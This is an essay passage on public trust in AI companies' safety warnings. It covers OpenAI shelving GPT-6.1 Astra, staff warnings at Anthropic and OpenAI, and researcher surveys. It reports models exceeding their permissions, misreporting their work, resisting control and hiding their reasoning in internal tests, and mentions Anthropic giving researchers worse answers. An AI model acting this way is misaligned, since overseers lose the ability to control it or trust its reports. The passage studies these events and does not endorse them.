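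A month later OpenAI dropped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was scrapping the release because of concerns its researchers had raised in internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one about keeping to what it had permission to do and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

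This decision differs from GPT-2 in almost every way that had made critics suspicious. OpenAI was admitting that a new model was worse than the old one in two respects, not showing off an achievement, and it offered journalists no demonstration. It also gave up a product launch, so the decision is better evidence of sincere concern than the few weeks' delay to its free open model in 2025. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, which a company might hold back for that reason alone. Outsiders also could not run the tests.

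On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) summarised the findings. Both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. In internal tests the models had been hard or impossible to control, and at times had hidden how they reached an answer. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

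Readers had to take this warning on trust, as they had with OpenAI's in 2019, because most of the evidence was inside the companies. The objection that such warnings are hype fits this one badly, since a company using danger as advertising would hardly want its staff to add, as these people did, that they feared its leaders would put profit first. The Democratic politicians whom Raw Story quoted took the warning at face value. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

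### What surveys can say about trust

All these reactions come from people who chose to speak, and most of them were already well known. Surveys should give a better idea of what ordinary researchers think, but they contain little information on this question.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reported a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believed was the largest of its kind so far. Only 3% named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as their greatest worry about AI. Researchers were more optimistic than the public about the benefits of AI, but the two groups ranked its risks surprisingly similarly. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that a few powerful voices had dominated the public debate and did not represent the field.

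The 3% counts only researchers whose greatest worry was human extinction and leaves out anyone who ranked it second, so it can't show whether researchers had stopped listening to warnings. A person who dismissed extinction could still think Mythos a serious hacking tool. The survey was also too early to record reactions to Anthropic's announcement. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team ran it in the summer of 2024, nearly two years before.

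The 2019 survey asked directly about trust, but Zhang and colleagues showed each person only five organisations, picked at random from a longer list. Only some respondents therefore rated OpenAI, and none rated Anthropic, which did not exist yet.

No survey isolates the effect of withholding GPT-2 or GPT-4 on whether researchers believe later warnings. Measuring it would have required asking the same people about their trust in AI companies before and after each decision. Even then, it would have been hard to separate that effect from everything else the companies did in those years, such as taking on investors, releasing chatbots and, in Anthropic's case, secretly giving researchers worse answers.
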